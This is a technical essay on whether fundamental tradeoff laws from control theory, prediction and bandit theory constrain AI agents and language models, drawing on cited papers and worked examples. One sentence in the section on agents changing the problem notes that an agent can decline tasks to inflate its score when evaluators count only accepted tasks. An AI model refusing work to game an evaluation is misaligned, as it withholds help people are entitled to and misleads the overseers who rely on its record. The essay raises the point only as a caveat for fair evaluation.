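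Cover's theorem is a conservation law in which the possible sequences take the place of frequency, and they have the properties that make frequency useful. Each sequence has its own count of mistakes, the predictor's guesses do not change the sequence, and all sequences have equal weight. The theorem holds for every predictor, linear or not, that has no access to future outcomes. However, it applies only to prediction, and an agent's actions usually affect what it observes next.

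Like Bode's integral, the theorem can require only very small losses in exchange for a gain. Suppose we want a predictor that makes few mistakes when one bit is much rarer than the other. For each sequence of 1,000 bits, set the allowed number of mistakes to the number of times the rarer bit occurs, plus a constant. This list is stable, and a constant of about 13 brings its average to 500. By the theorem, some predictor makes about 313 mistakes on any sequence with 300 ones, without knowing beforehand that ones will be rare. On the least favourable sequences it makes about 513, which is 13 more than coin flipping. The loss is this small because nearly all sequences have about as many ones as zeros, so it is spread over a huge number of them.

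### Kraft's inequality and language models

Rakhlin and Sridharan extend the theorem to alphabets of k letters, where every predictor has an error rate of 1 − 1/k, averaged over all sequences. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this average error rate is 99.998 percent for both the best language model and random guessing.

A more detailed law also holds for language models. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The probabilities of all strings of a given length sum to 1, so training can move probability between these strings but cannot change the total.

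A string with probability p(x) has an ideal code length of ℓ(x) = −log₂ p(x) bits, and standard compression methods come very close to this. *The No Free Lunch Theorem* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) uses the same idea to compress the labels in a data set. With a model's probabilities, the labels can be stored in at most two bits more than the ideal length, whether or not the model's top guesses are right.

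For a language model, the sum of 2^(−ℓ(x)) over all strings of a given length is therefore exactly 1. More generally, Kraft's inequality limits the sum to at most 1 for any code in which no codeword is the beginning of another. For example, four strings can each have a two-bit codeword. If one gets a one-bit codeword instead, at least two of the others need three bits or more.

A model's total probability is conserved, but its average code length over all strings of a given length only has a lower bound that holds for every model. The average reaches that bound when the model gives every string the same probability, and any preference among strings raises it.

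Neither limit has to cause a loss that matters. There are 50,000^10 strings of ten tokens, or about 10^47, and a model that assigned them equal probability would need 156 bits for each. Nearly all of them are nonsense. Suppose, for illustration, that 10^20 make sense, and that a model divides 99 percent of its probability equally among these and the rest equally among the others. A sensible string now takes about 66 bits and a nonsensical one about 163. Compared with the equal-probability model, this one uses about 90 fewer bits on every string that anyone is likely to write, and less than 7 more on each of the others.

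Patterned sequences are rare among all possible sequences. A bound that Goldblum and colleagues quote implies that at most one bit string in 512 has a description ten or more bits shorter than the string. A predictor can therefore make fewer mistakes on patterned strings by making more on the many patternless ones. Rakhlin and Sridharan recommend designing predictors this way, by accepting more mistakes on sequences that are unlikely to occur.

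Kraft's inequality is binding when plausible strings compete in the same context. The probabilities sum to 1 separately after each prompt, so a model can favour formal English after a formal prompt and slang after a casual one. But if a text continues in two ways equally often, no model can give each continuation more than half the probability. The formula of Longpre and colleagues includes a constant for this kind of loss, which neither more data nor a larger model removes.

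### Whether other weights would restore the cost

Someone who believes agents face a law like Bode's could object that nonsense should never have had equal weight. With better weights, gains in one place might again require losses in another.

For predicting bits, only equal weights on all sequences give an exact law. If the weights favour a 1 after some history, a predictor that guesses 1 there will do better on average than an otherwise identical one that guesses 0. So all predictors tie only if 0 and 1 have equal weight after every history, which makes all sequences equally weighted. The no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s apply similar equal weights to supervised learning. Goldblum and colleagues object that such weights fall almost entirely on incompressible data, unlike the data people want to learn from.

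Other weights can still leave a minimum average error. If each bit is independently a 1 with probability 0.7, every predictor is wrong at least 30 percent of the time on average. But this minimum isn't a tradeoff, because a bad predictor can improve without getting worse anywhere that matters.

For agents that act, the weights apply to environments. Even without weights, one can prove that every agent has a weakness somewhere. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that, over all computable environments, no policy can do at least as well as another everywhere and better somewhere. The proof uses an environment that responds identically to both policies until they first choose different actions, then gives the maximum reward forever for one choice and no reward forever for the other. This does not show that fixing one weakness makes another worse.

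Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed weighting each environment by 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. These weights favour simple environments, and the best argument for them is that real data tend to have simple patterns. The weights also do not depend on anyone's list of tasks.

They do depend on the programming language. For pure prediction this matters little, because changing the language changes the number of mistakes by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter show that agents have no such guarantee. An agent that expects disaster from an action may never try it, and so never discover that it was wrong. In a contrived language, most of the weight goes to an environment that stops all rewards once the agent departs from a chosen policy. This can make any computable policy look nearly optimal, including one that does nothing.

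Another of their constructions does produce an exact law for agents. It applies to an agent that has two possible actions and is scored only on its first m steps. Each environment has 2^m equally weighted versions, each of which swaps the two actions at a different set of steps. Averaged over these versions, every policy earns the same reward. If the right action always earns 1 and the wrong one 0, the law is Cover's theorem again, because the agent has to guess at each step whether its actions are swapped.

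These weights treat all ways of naming the actions alike, which has some merit because the names are arbitrary. But they describe a world in which a car's brake and accelerator may swap places at any moment. Leike and Hutter themselves call the language behind these weights unnatural.

Finding a rule that excludes unnatural languages is hard. It doesn't help to require that an ordinary language can describe the new one briefly, because describing the swaps takes little more than stating m. The reverse requirement, that the new language can imitate the ordinary one with a short program, works better, but someone still has to choose the ordinary language.

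In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to avoid that choice by letting universal computers imitate each other at random and giving more weight to those that appeared more often in the long run. Müller proved that no stable set of weights exists for all computers, although some restricted sets of computers have one. Müller also argues that every other attempt will face a similar problem, because one can always rename the strings that computers produce.

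Alexander and Hutter (2021) use a more modest symmetry in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*. They choose a language that gives every environment the same weight as a twin whose rewards have the opposite sign. An agent that ignores rewards behaves the same way in both, so its gains in one exactly cancel its losses in the other, and its overall score is 0. An agent that pays attention to rewards can sometimes work out which twin it is in and do well in both, so the cancellation is a law only for agents that ignore rewards.

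This suggests that a tradeoff between environments could survive without arbitrary weights if the agent cannot tell the environments apart before it has to act. Suppose half the people who ask a coding agent to clean up a folder want their log files deleted and half want them kept, and nothing in the request or the folder shows which. Any change that satisfies more of one group will disappoint equally many of the other. Here the weights come from counting users, so they do not depend on a programming language. But the agent might also be able to ask the user, depending on the choice of environment and adversary.

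## Choosing what takes the place of plant and disturbance

Bode's theorem assumes that neither the plant nor the disturbance depends on which controller the designer chooses. Both assumptions can fail for agents. For example, a coding agent that can ask the user about the log files changes the problem it has to solve. The assumptions hold best when the agent is a neural network controlling a physical system that engineers already understand.

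### A neural network balancing a stick

In *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?*, Xu, Lee and colleagues (2021) simulated a one-metre pole hinged to a cart and built controllers that keep the pole upright by pushing the cart. They hid the top part of the pole from the camera and gave the controller only the horizontal position of the highest point still visible.

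When the tip is visible, the plant has an unstable pole but no zero outside the unit circle. Hiding the top creates such a zero, and hiding more moves the zero closer to the pole. If the unstable pole is at p and the zero at q, every stabilising linear, time-invariant controller satisfies

peak noise amplification ≥ |(pq − 1)/(p − q)|

Noise amplification at a given frequency is the ratio of the change in the point's actual position to the sensor error that causes it. The system is almost linear near the upright position, and Xu and colleagues argue that the bound then covers all controllers, which would include neural networks.

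The bound becomes infinite if the visible point is about 9 centimetres above the hinge. When the pole starts to fall, the cart slides the other way and this point stays where it is, so a controller that observes only this point cannot detect the fall.

Xu and colleagues tested two kinds of controller. One was a reinforcement-learning policy that received the last 200 position readings and earned a reward for every step it kept the pole up. The other was a conventional robust controller designed from a linear model fitted to recorded data. The position readings were either exact or estimated by a network from camera images. The network's typical error was 0.03 percent of the range with depth images and 0.25 percent with colour images.

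The table gives the percentage of trials in which the pole stayed up for the full ten seconds. The bounds follow from the simulation's masses and its 50 steps per second.

| Visible part of the pole | Lower bound on noise amplification | Learned policy: exact / depth / colour | Conventional controller: exact / depth / colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 100 / 100 / 58 | 76 / 66 / 35 |
| 90% | 2.1 | 100 / 99 / 1 | 57 / 41 / 31 |
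| 80% | 2.9 | 100 / 69 / 0 | 26 / 0 / 0 |
| 70% | 3.9 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

Both kinds of controller did worse as the bound rose, and noisier readings hurt the learned policy much more when part of the pole was hidden. This is good evidence that plants that are hard for conventional controllers are also hard for learned ones.

The experiment is weaker evidence that the bound itself caused the failures. Xu and colleagues measured how long the pole stayed up, not how much the controllers amplified noise. With 70 percent of the pole visible, the learned policy failed in every trial even when there was no sensor noise to amplify. The pole and zero in the bound also force a peak in the sensitivity to other disturbances, which may explain part of that failure. Learning was probably harder too, since training took longer as more of the pole was hidden.

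In this experiment the cart, the pole and the camera's view are fixed, while the designer can choose the policy and the network that reads the images. *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2019) proves a tradeoff that comes instead from what the designer does not know about the sensor. Its controllers also rely on a learned reading of a camera, and the designer estimates the sensor's noise from limited training data. The most accurate estimator for that noise tends to do poorly when the noise in use is different. More varied training data makes the system more robust but less accurate under the expected conditions. Better knowledge of the noise should therefore weaken this tradeoff even if the plant stays the same.

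### Limits measured in bits

Some limits apply to every controller because they concern only the information it receives. The best known is the data-rate theorem.

Consider again the plant whose deviation doubles at every step. Suppose the controller knows only that the deviation lies somewhere in an interval of width L. One step later the interval is 2L wide. If the sensor can send one of M different messages per step, the best it can do is to say which of M equal pieces contains the deviation. The controller can then shift that piece towards zero but cannot make it narrower. If new disturbances add a width of W at each step, then

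L(t+1) = 2L(t)/M + W

With two messages, the interval grows by W at every step. With three it settles at 3W, and with four at 2W. A choice between two messages carries exactly one bit, so this plant needs more than one bit per step to keep the interval bounded.

For linear plants in general, the data rate must exceed the sum of log₂|p| over the plant's unstable poles. That sum is the total in Bode's integral, expressed in bits. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) credits Tatikonda and Mitter with one of the more general versions of the theorem, and Nair and Evans with a version for noisy plants. In *Data Rate Theorem for Stabilization Over Time-Varying Feedback Channels* (2009), Minero, Franceschetti and colleagues allow arbitrarily large disturbances and a link whose data rate changes over time.

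The theorem assumes a fixed plant and a fixed data rate for the link, but the designer may choose any way of encoding the measurements and any rule for acting on them, including a neural network with memory. The bound is therefore universal. It is also strict, because for every rate above the threshold, some controller succeeds.

But the data-rate limit is often not binding. The pole in the simulation by Xu and colleagues needs only about 0.09 bits per step, or 4.6 bits per second. The camera sends far more than that, 50 images a second of 12,000 pixels each, yet the learned policy still failed with colour images. The difficulty came from what the camera could capture and how accurately the network extracted information from it.

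The plant's growth rate does not have to be constant. *Stabilizing a system with an unbounded random gain* (2018) shows that a finite number of bits can be enough to stabilise a plant that grows by a random factor at each step, even when that factor has no upper limit. According to *Invariance Properties*, keeping the state near a point, keeping it inside a region and stabilising it from any starting state are the same problem for a linear plant but fundamentally different problems for a nonlinear one. Anyone who claims a minimum data rate for an agent would have to say which of these the agent is meant to do.

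Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, derive a limit that does not require a linear plant either. They measure control by how many bits of entropy it removes from the system's state. Their bound is

entropy removed with a measurement ≤ the most that any action could remove without one + information gained from the measurement

Suppose the system is a single bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the controller can only leave it alone or flip it. Without a sensor, the controller cannot reduce the bit's entropy. With a perfect sensor it can always end at 0, so one bit of information removes one bit of entropy. A sensor that is wrong 10 percent of the time provides 0.53 bits of information. The system then ends at 0 in 90 percent of cases, which leaves 0.47 bits of entropy, so this controller also reaches the bound.

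The proof is short. After any reading, the controller takes one of its available actions, which can remove no more entropy than the best action ever could. The reading can therefore help only by narrowing down the state before the action. Touchette and Lloyd specify in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* that the first term must be a maximum over all possible starting uncertainties, because a reading can leave the controller in a situation where one of its actions works unusually well.

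For the doubling plant, every action shifts the state after the plant has doubled the uncertainty, so the first term is −1 bit. The controller needs one bit per step just to keep the entropy from rising, which agrees with the data-rate theorem. Leighton's bound follows the same logic and also covers controllers with an internal state. In a steady state, such a controller must build up its correlation with the system as fast as the system's behavior reduces it.

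Touchette and Lloyd's result is an inequality and does not imply a waterbed effect, although they call feedback control "essentially a zero sum game". A controller can waste its information and gain nothing, and using that information well does not force it to do worse elsewhere. Low entropy also does not guarantee success, because a program that always crashes has a very predictable state. Touchette and Lloyd describe limiting entropy only as a prerequisite for control.

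The bound is much less informative about an agent that takes many steps. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) calls the multi-step version "very weak", because the result shows only that some strategy obeys the bound. The sum of the information gained at each step leaves out correlations between earlier measurements and later actions. An agent with memory depends on those correlations, for example when it reads a file at the first step and uses its contents at the tenth.

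Prediction has a similar limit. Fang and Zhu (2019), in *Fundamental Limitations in Sequential Prediction and Recursive Algorithms*, consider any algorithm that predicts the next number in a sequence from the earlier ones. They prove that

root-mean-square error ≥ 2^h / √(2πe)

where h is the entropy of the next number given all the earlier ones. Subtracting a prediction from the next number shifts its distribution without making it narrower, so the error has an entropy of at least h. Among all errors with that entropy, normally distributed ones have the smallest root-mean-square size.

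The bound applies to every predictor, but for some sequences no predictor can reach it. If the next number is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1 whatever came before, the bound is 0.48, but the best possible predictor has an error of 0.58. Fang and Zhu also give a bound on the largest possible error. In this example that bound is 1, and the best predictor reaches it.

Here the sequence is fixed while the predictor can vary. The proof allows a sequence with any distribution, but the same h limits every predictor only if the predictors do not influence the sequence. A language model in a conversation does influence the sequence. If the model asks a yes-or-no question, the user's next message becomes much easier to predict, so h depends on the model's policy.

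### What instability would mean for a language model

The data-rate theorem and Bode's integral both depend on how fast a deviation grows when nothing corrects it. For language-model agents, the usual candidate for this growth is compounding error, the idea that small mistakes add up over a long task until the agent fails.

In the simplest version, an agent gets each step right with probability p, so it completes t steps without a mistake with probability p^t. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this into a formula for the longest task an agent can complete with a success rate of s:

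H = ln(s) / ln(p)

By the formula, an agent with 99 percent accuracy per step has an even chance of completing a 69-step task, and an agent with 99.9 percent accuracy has the same chance at 693 steps. A small improvement in accuracy can therefore make an agent much more capable, although people often treat compounding as a reason for pessimism about long tasks.

The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable, that mistakes are independent and that the agent never corrects one. An agent that makes a mistake in 1 percent of its steps but repairs nine out of ten mistakes before they matter has the longer horizon of 693 steps. The formula is therefore a limit only on agents that cannot repair their mistakes.

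It also does not describe an unstable pole, because a mistake does not have to grow, even though the chance of at least one mistake approaches 1 as the task gets longer.

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption of equal reliability with a simple task. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The models did not have to plan or remember any facts. All but the smallest were almost perfectly accurate on the first turn. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in the main test fell below 50 percent accuracy within 15 turns.

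If a model's addition mistake in turn 10 makes its total 7 too high, every later total will also be 7 too high unless the model corrects that mistake or makes another. In control terms, the task has a pole at exactly 1, on the border between stable and unstable. Sinha and colleagues separated this effect from the models' reliability by checking whether each update was right given the previous total, even when that total was wrong.

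This reliability also fell over time. To find out why, they edited the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower when the record contained more mistakes, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger models coped better with long, error-free records, but still made more mistakes when the record contained mistakes.

Self-conditioning is closer to an unstable pole, because mistakes make further mistakes more likely. But the instability comes from the model, which designers can change because it is part of the controller. At turn 100, versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering were about as accurate when every earlier answer in the record was wrong as when every one was right. Removing the earlier turns also reduced the effect, but asking the model to check its own answers did not eliminate it.

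The length of task that models could manage also varied widely. When models had to add many numbers in a single turn, GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps with at least 80 percent accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. Sinha and colleagues describe their results as observations about current models, which date from 2025, not as properties that every model with this architecture must have. They had also already found a way to remove part of the decline in accuracy.

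An instability in the plant would have to persist when the designer changes the model. For instance, a coding agent might put a wrong assumption into a shared file, and other people might then write more and more code that relies on it. The work needed to fix it would grow even if the agent did nothing further. This is probably a better analogue of an unstable pole, but a theorem would need a growth rate that can be measured independently of the agent.

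### Imitating an expert

When an agent learns by copying, its errors can compound exponentially. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) studies a learner that sees recordings of an expert controlling a plant and must then control it alone. The learner does not know how the plant responds to actions, and it cannot experiment or ask the expert for more help.

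One of their examples is a plant with a single unknown sign. With a growth factor of 2, it is

x(t+1) = ±2x(t) + u(t)

The sign is fixed, but the controller does not know it. Under the rule u = kx, the deviation is multiplied at each step by |2 + k| if the sign is plus and |2 − k| if it is minus. For any k between −2 and 2, these factors add up to exactly 4, so reducing the factor to 0.5 for one sign raises it to 3.5 for the other. This is an exact waterbed effect, with the tradeoff between two possible plants instead of between frequencies.

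However, it covers only a limited set of controllers. A controller outside that set can alternate between k = −2 and k = 2. Whichever sign is correct, one of the two steps cancels the deviation completely, and the deviation never exceeds four times its original size before then. A controller with memory can also determine the sign from the plant's response to its first action and then cancel the deviation. The alternating rule resembles the periodic controllers that Khargonekar and colleagues used to exceed the limit on gain margins.

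The main theorem of Simchowitz and colleagues is more surprising because its plants are stable. Disturbances die out quickly whether the controller does nothing or the expert is in control. But the expert's recordings are consistent with two different plants. In one of them, a learner that copies the expert in the recorded situations will make deviations grow in a direction absent from the recordings.

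If the learner's error on the expert's recordings is ε, its error after controlling the system for H steps is at least a constant times 1.05^H·ε, up to a ceiling. For 100 steps, 1.05^H is about 130. The theorem covers every training algorithm that uses only the recordings and produces a simple policy, meaning one that responds smoothly to the state, has no memory and adds the same kind of randomness in every state.

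Simchowitz and colleagues also ran simulations of such a plant. As training continued, a standard imitator predicted the expert's actions better but controlled the plant worse. Random actions did better than every learned policy because the plant was stable by itself. Policies that committed to several actions at a time avoided the exponential growth, so the 1.05^H result is a class-bound tradeoff.

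Another of their theorems covers all policies, including those with memory and arbitrary randomness, when the plants may be unstable without control. The error then grows like 2^H until it reaches a ceiling. The construction needs a plant with enough dimensions, about 43 for a task of 100 steps. No choice of policy alone prevents the exponential growth, but better information can. The growth disappears if the expert's recordings cover a wide enough range of situations, or if the learner knows the plant and restricts itself to policies that stabilise it.

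Neither theorem applies directly to an agent that acts by writing text. Language models choose from a finite set of tokens, so they can match the expert's choice exactly most of the time, while a controller that chooses a continuous force almost always has at least a small error. Simchowitz and colleagues cite earlier work showing that errors in the discrete case grow at most polynomially with the length of the task. In some settings, the usual way of training language models removes this growth entirely. The exponential results are more relevant to agents that steer robots.

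### When the agent can change the problem

Each of these limits depends on holding something fixed that a more capable agent, or its designer, might be able to change.

| Limit | What stays fixed | A change that removes or relaxes the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Noise amplification for the pole on a cart | The point that the camera sees | Let the camera see the tip |
| Data-rate theorem | The plant's growth rate | Use a longer pole, which falls more slowly |
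| Touchette and Lloyd's bound | The list of possible actions | Add an action that resets the system |
| Fang and Zhu's bound | The statistics of the sequence | Ask a question with few possible answers |
| Exponential error in imitation | No contact with the plant or expert after the recordings | Let the expert correct the agent's mistakes |

The theorems still hold under these changes. If the agent slows a plant's growth from a factor of 2 to 1.5, the data-rate theorem remains true, but stabilizing the plant takes only 0.58 bits per step. Nobody can use the theorem to predict how well the agent will do without knowing how far the agent can change the plant.

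Language-model agents have many options of this kind. An agent with a calculator would make far fewer mistakes in the running-total task, although Sinha and colleagues point out that calling the right tools also requires reliable execution. A coding agent that saves a copy of the repository before each edit can undo, in a few steps, mistakes that would otherwise be permanent. If its developers retrain it on its failures, the assumption that learning stops before deployment no longer holds.

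An agent can also decline a task, which makes its record look better if the evaluator counts only the tasks it accepts. A fair comparison therefore has to give declined tasks a score. Doing nothing is safe only if the situation is stable by itself. It would be a good choice for the stable plants of Simchowitz and colleagues if copying the expert did not matter, but it fails for the pole on the cart.

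An adversary who knows the controller can make a conservation law more binding, because the designer can no longer put the amplification at frequencies where no disturbance occurs. For the doubling plant, such an adversary will push at the frequency where sensitivity is highest. The best gain is then 1.5, which gives a sensitivity of 2 at every frequency. No linear, time-invariant controller can have a lower peak, because the average of ln|S| over frequency must be at least ln 2.

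The timing of the adversary's choice also matters. The controllers that alternate or remember can handle the plant with the unknown sign because the sign never changes. If an adversary instead chooses the sign at every step, after seeing the correction, one of the two signs always makes the deviation at least double. This limit applies to every controller, whereas the tradeoff between the two signs applied only to some. A person who rewrites a web page after watching how a browsing agent reacts has some of the same advantage, though usually not at every step.

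A defender of a law can respond to all these options by counting them as part of the plant. Whether this works depends on the case. An agent that has to delete or keep the log files without asking disappoints half of the users on average. Now let it ask a fraction q of them, chosen at random. It will be wrong for (1 − q)/2 of all users, so

share of users disappointed + q/2 = 1/2

This equation holds for every agent that follows the answers it gets and otherwise has to guess. Including the user in the plant restores the conservation law, but the tradeoff is now between mistakes and interruptions. This version is probably more useful, because an operator can decide how many interruptions to accept to prevent one mistake.

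If the agent instead moves the files to an archive, hardly anyone is disappointed, because users who wanted them gone have a clean folder and users who wanted them kept can still find them. The defender could enlarge the plant again and point out that the archive takes up disk space, but the amount is tiny and has little to do with the original claim. Repeatedly enlarging the plant in this way can protect a supposed law from any counterexample, but the law then amounts to little more than the observation that every action has some drawback.

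Enlarging the plant therefore seems reasonable only if the defender can list the agent's options and calculate the limit from that list before seeing what the agent does. This is hardly possible for an agent that can install software, write its own tools and contact anyone. It is much easier if an operator restricts the agent to certain tools, limits the number of questions it can ask and blocks internet access. A bound proved for that set-up covers every policy the agent might run within it, but someone has to work it out again whenever the operator adds a tool.

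## Proving a bound for every reinforcement learner

A proof that covers every policy an agent might run cannot depend on how a particular policy works. The usual method compares two environments that require different actions but produce almost the same observations. Any policy behaves much the same way in both until it has collected enough evidence to tell them apart, so if it does very well in one during that time, it does badly in the other.

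### A bandit with two arms

The simplest setting for this argument is the multi-armed bandit. In each round the agent chooses one of K actions, called arms, and receives a noisy reward. It does not see the rewards the other arms would have given. Its regret here is the expected reward it loses by not always choosing the best arm.

Suppose there are two arms and 10,000 rounds, and the reward noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The agent is in one of two environments, Low or High, named after arm 2's average reward.

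| Environment | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Cost of choosing the wrong arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| High | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.04 |

A designer who thinks Low is more likely might want the agent's regret there to be at most 10. The agent can then choose arm 2 at most 250 times on average in Low, since each choice adds 0.04 to its regret. Those 250 rewards are its only evidence about the environment, because arm 1 gives the same rewards in both. Their average has a standard error of about 0.063 and the two possible means are only 0.08 apart, so the agent often can't tell which environment it is in.

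The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and Pinsker's inequality turn this into a bound. The KL divergence measures how much evidence an observation provides, on average, for telling two distributions apart. For one reward from arm 2 it is 0.08²/2 = 0.0032, so for 250 rewards it is 0.8. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event then differs between Low and High by at most √(0.8/2), or 0.6325.

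The agent chooses arm 2 at most 250 times on average in Low. In High, this average can be at most 0.6325 × 10,000 = 6,325 higher, so it is at most 6,575. The agent therefore chooses arm 1 at least 3,425 times on average in High. Each of these choices adds 0.04 to its regret, so its regret in High is at least 137.

The calculation does not depend on how the agent chooses. The agent could be a short program, a large language model or a person with a notebook, and its choices could be random. More computing power would not help, because the agent would still lack evidence.

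The size of the gap between the arms was arbitrary. For a regret of at most B in Low, the gap that gives the strongest bound is 4/(9B), and the result over n rounds is

regret in High ≥ 4n/(27B) − B

With n = 10,000, lowering B from 20 to 10 raises the minimum regret in High from 54 to 138, and lowering it to 5 raises the minimum to 291. The two regrets are equal at about 27, so no agent can guarantee a lower regret in every two-armed problem of this kind.

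This bound is universal, but it is not a conservation law, because an agent can do badly in both environments. Unlike Cover's theorem, it needs no weights over a huge set of sequences, so the objection that most of those sequences are unnatural does not apply. It does require that both environments could actually occur.

### The cost of favouring one action

*The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) extends this argument to any number of arms. If the worst-case regret against one action is B, then the worst-case regret against some other action is at least of order nK/B, where n is the number of rounds and K is the number of arms. One motivation is a company trying new strategies that wants especially small regret if its existing strategy turns out to be the best.

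For n = 10,000, K = 2 and B = 10, nK/B is 2,000, but this figure leaves out a constant. With the constants that Lattimore proves, two actions with worst-case regrets R₁ and R₂ must satisfy

(R₁ + 2)(R₂ + 2) ≥ n/64

The right-hand side is about 156, so a regret of 10 against one action forces a regret of only 11 against the other. The direct calculation for two arms gave 138, which shows how much weaker the constants in a general proof can be. Quoting the result as "10 here means 2,000 there" overstates what the theorem guarantees.

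Lattimore also gives an algorithm that achieves any combination of regrets on the frontier, up to a factor of 252. This factor is too large to be useful over 10,000 rounds, where even always choosing the wrong arm gives a regret of at most 10,000. But it does not grow with the number of rounds or arms, so the theorem correctly describes how the best possible tradeoff scales with both. In a simulation with two arms and 5,000 rounds, the algorithm was set to target regrets of about 17 and 292. It did significantly better than a balanced algorithm when the favoured arm was best, and significantly worse otherwise.

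With more than two arms, the designer has little freedom. If the regret against one arm stays constant as n grows, the regret against every other arm must grow in proportion to n. The smallest regret and the order of preference among the arms determine the whole frontier up to a factor of log K.

*Causal Bandits* (2024) gives a similar lower bound on a product of regrets for agents that try to exploit helpful structure. In some environments, an intermediate observation with few possible values accounts for how the actions affect the reward, so an agent can learn much faster by using it. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, an agent's worst-case regret in these environments multiplied by its worst-case regret across all environments must be at least the number of actions times the number of rounds. With 100 actions, 4 intermediate values and 10,000 rounds, an agent that ignores the structure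 can keep its regret to about 1,000 in every environment. An agent that fully exploits the structure can reduce its regret to about 200 where the structure exists, but its regret in other environments may then reach about 5,000.

These universal bounds constrain an agent mainly when it has little time or its regret guarantee must be close to zero. A regret of 100 over 10,000 rounds is 1 percent of a reward unit per round, and the best balanced guarantee per round halves each time the number of rounds quadruples. In a fixed environment with a clear gap between the arms, good algorithms do much better, and their regret grows only like log n. The bounds also depend on noise, because if each arm's reward never varied, the agent could find the best arm by trying each one once.

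### When the agent sees every payoff

The bandit agent has to give up reward to get information. If it also saw the reward arm 2 would have given in each round, it would collect evidence of 0.0032 per round whichever arm it chose. Over 10,000 rounds the evidence would total 32, compared with 0.8 for the agent that chose arm 2 only 250 times. The designer could then keep the regret in Low small without leaving the agent nearly unable to distinguish High from Low.

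In the experts problem, an algorithm divides its weight among N sources of advice at each step and then sees how much each one earned. *Regret to the best vs. regret to the average* (Even-Dar, Kearns and colleagues, 2008) compares such an algorithm with both the best single expert and the average of all experts. An algorithm can match the average by keeping its weights equal, but many standard algorithms fall short of it.

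For example, suppose two experts take turns earning 1 and 0. Each time the first expert earns 1, a typical algorithm raises its weight, say from 0.50 to 0.51. The second expert then earns 1 when its weight is only 0.49, so the algorithm earns 0.01 less than it would have with equal weights. Over 10,000 steps, these losses add up to 50, even though both experts and their average earned the same total.

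Even-Dar and colleagues prove that this happens to every "difference algorithm", meaning one whose weights depend only on how far one expert's total is ahead of the other's, when there are two experts and each payoff is 0 or 1. The proof again compares two situations:

1. One expert wins every time. If the algorithm needs 100 steps to raise that expert's weight from one half to two thirds, it loses about a third of a unit at each step, or about 33 in all. In at least one of these steps, the weight must rise by 1/600 or more.
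2. The same expert wins until the algorithm reaches that step, and then the experts take turns. The lead moves back and forth across the same point, so the algorithm loses at least 1/600 on each pair of steps. Over 10,000 steps it falls at least 8 short of the average.

An algorithm that takes 1,000 steps instead of 100 loses about 333 in the first situation, but its guaranteed loss in the second is less than 1. For all difference algorithms, the regret to the best expert times the regret to the average is at least of order T, the number of steps.

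However, the proof assumes that the algorithm returns to the same weights whenever the lead returns to the same value. One simple algorithm keeps equal weights until the best expert is far ahead of the worst, then starts a standard algorithm from scratch. If the experts take turns, it never changes its weights. By the time it starts learning, it is far enough ahead of the worst expert to offset any later losses. Its regret to the worst expert is therefore zero, while its regret to the best is N times that of the standard algorithm.

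Two more elaborate algorithms keep the regret to the average constant, no matter how long the task is. Phased Aggression restarts with faster updates as the experts' results diverge. D-Prod avoids restarts by including the average payoff in its update rule. For both, the regret to the best expert is only a logarithmic factor larger than the usual √T.

The product tradeoff therefore holds only for a particular class of algorithms. It looked general because that class includes most of the popular ones, such as exponential weights, which multiplies an expert's weight by a factor that depends on its latest payoff. A weaker limit applies to every algorithm. If the regret to the best expert grows no faster than √T, then the regret to the average must grow at least as fast as √T. This limit is hardly restrictive, because an algorithm can avoid it by accepting the extra logarithmic factor in its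 regret to the best expert.

### Low average regret and rare large losses

In a bandit problem, an algorithm with a low expected regret can still have a very high regret occasionally. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, study algorithms that achieve the lowest possible growth rate of expected regret. They prove that over T rounds,

probability that regret exceeds x ≈ 1/x

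for large values of x up to a fixed fraction of T. The approximation concerns the power of x and leaves out smaller factors. A regret ten times as large is thus only about ten times less likely, whereas for a normal distribution it would be almost impossible.

The result covers algorithms that reach the Lai–Robbins bound, a 1985 limit on how slowly expected regret can grow with log T, in every environment in a chosen family. Two well-known examples are KL-UCB, which picks the arm with the highest plausible average reward, and Thompson sampling, which picks each arm with the probability that it is the best. The tail is exactly 1/x only for some reward distributions, such as normal distributions with known variance. It is somewhat lighter when rewards are either 0 or 1. For KL-UCB, it falls like 1/x^1.41 when the two best arms have success rates of 80 and 68 percent, and like 1/x^1.13 when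 the rates are 80 and 76 percent.

The proof again uses two environments. Suppose the better arm really pays 1 on average and the other pays 0.5, with a standard deviation of 1. Now imagine an environment where the first arm pays −2 instead. An optimised algorithm chooses such a bad arm only about three times in 10,000 rounds. It will therefore also abandon the good arm if the first three or so rewards happen to look like they came from an arm that pays −2. The probability of this is roughly T^−1.44, or about 2 in a million for T = 10,000. Lowering the imagined arm's average further reduces the number of unlucky rewards needed and brings the exponent as close to −1 as one likes.

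Large losses therefore occur mostly when the best arm happens to give low rewards at the start. The algorithm then stops choosing that arm, so it rarely collects the data that would correct its low estimate. An overrated bad arm does much less damage, because the algorithm keeps choosing it and the poor rewards soon bring the estimate down.

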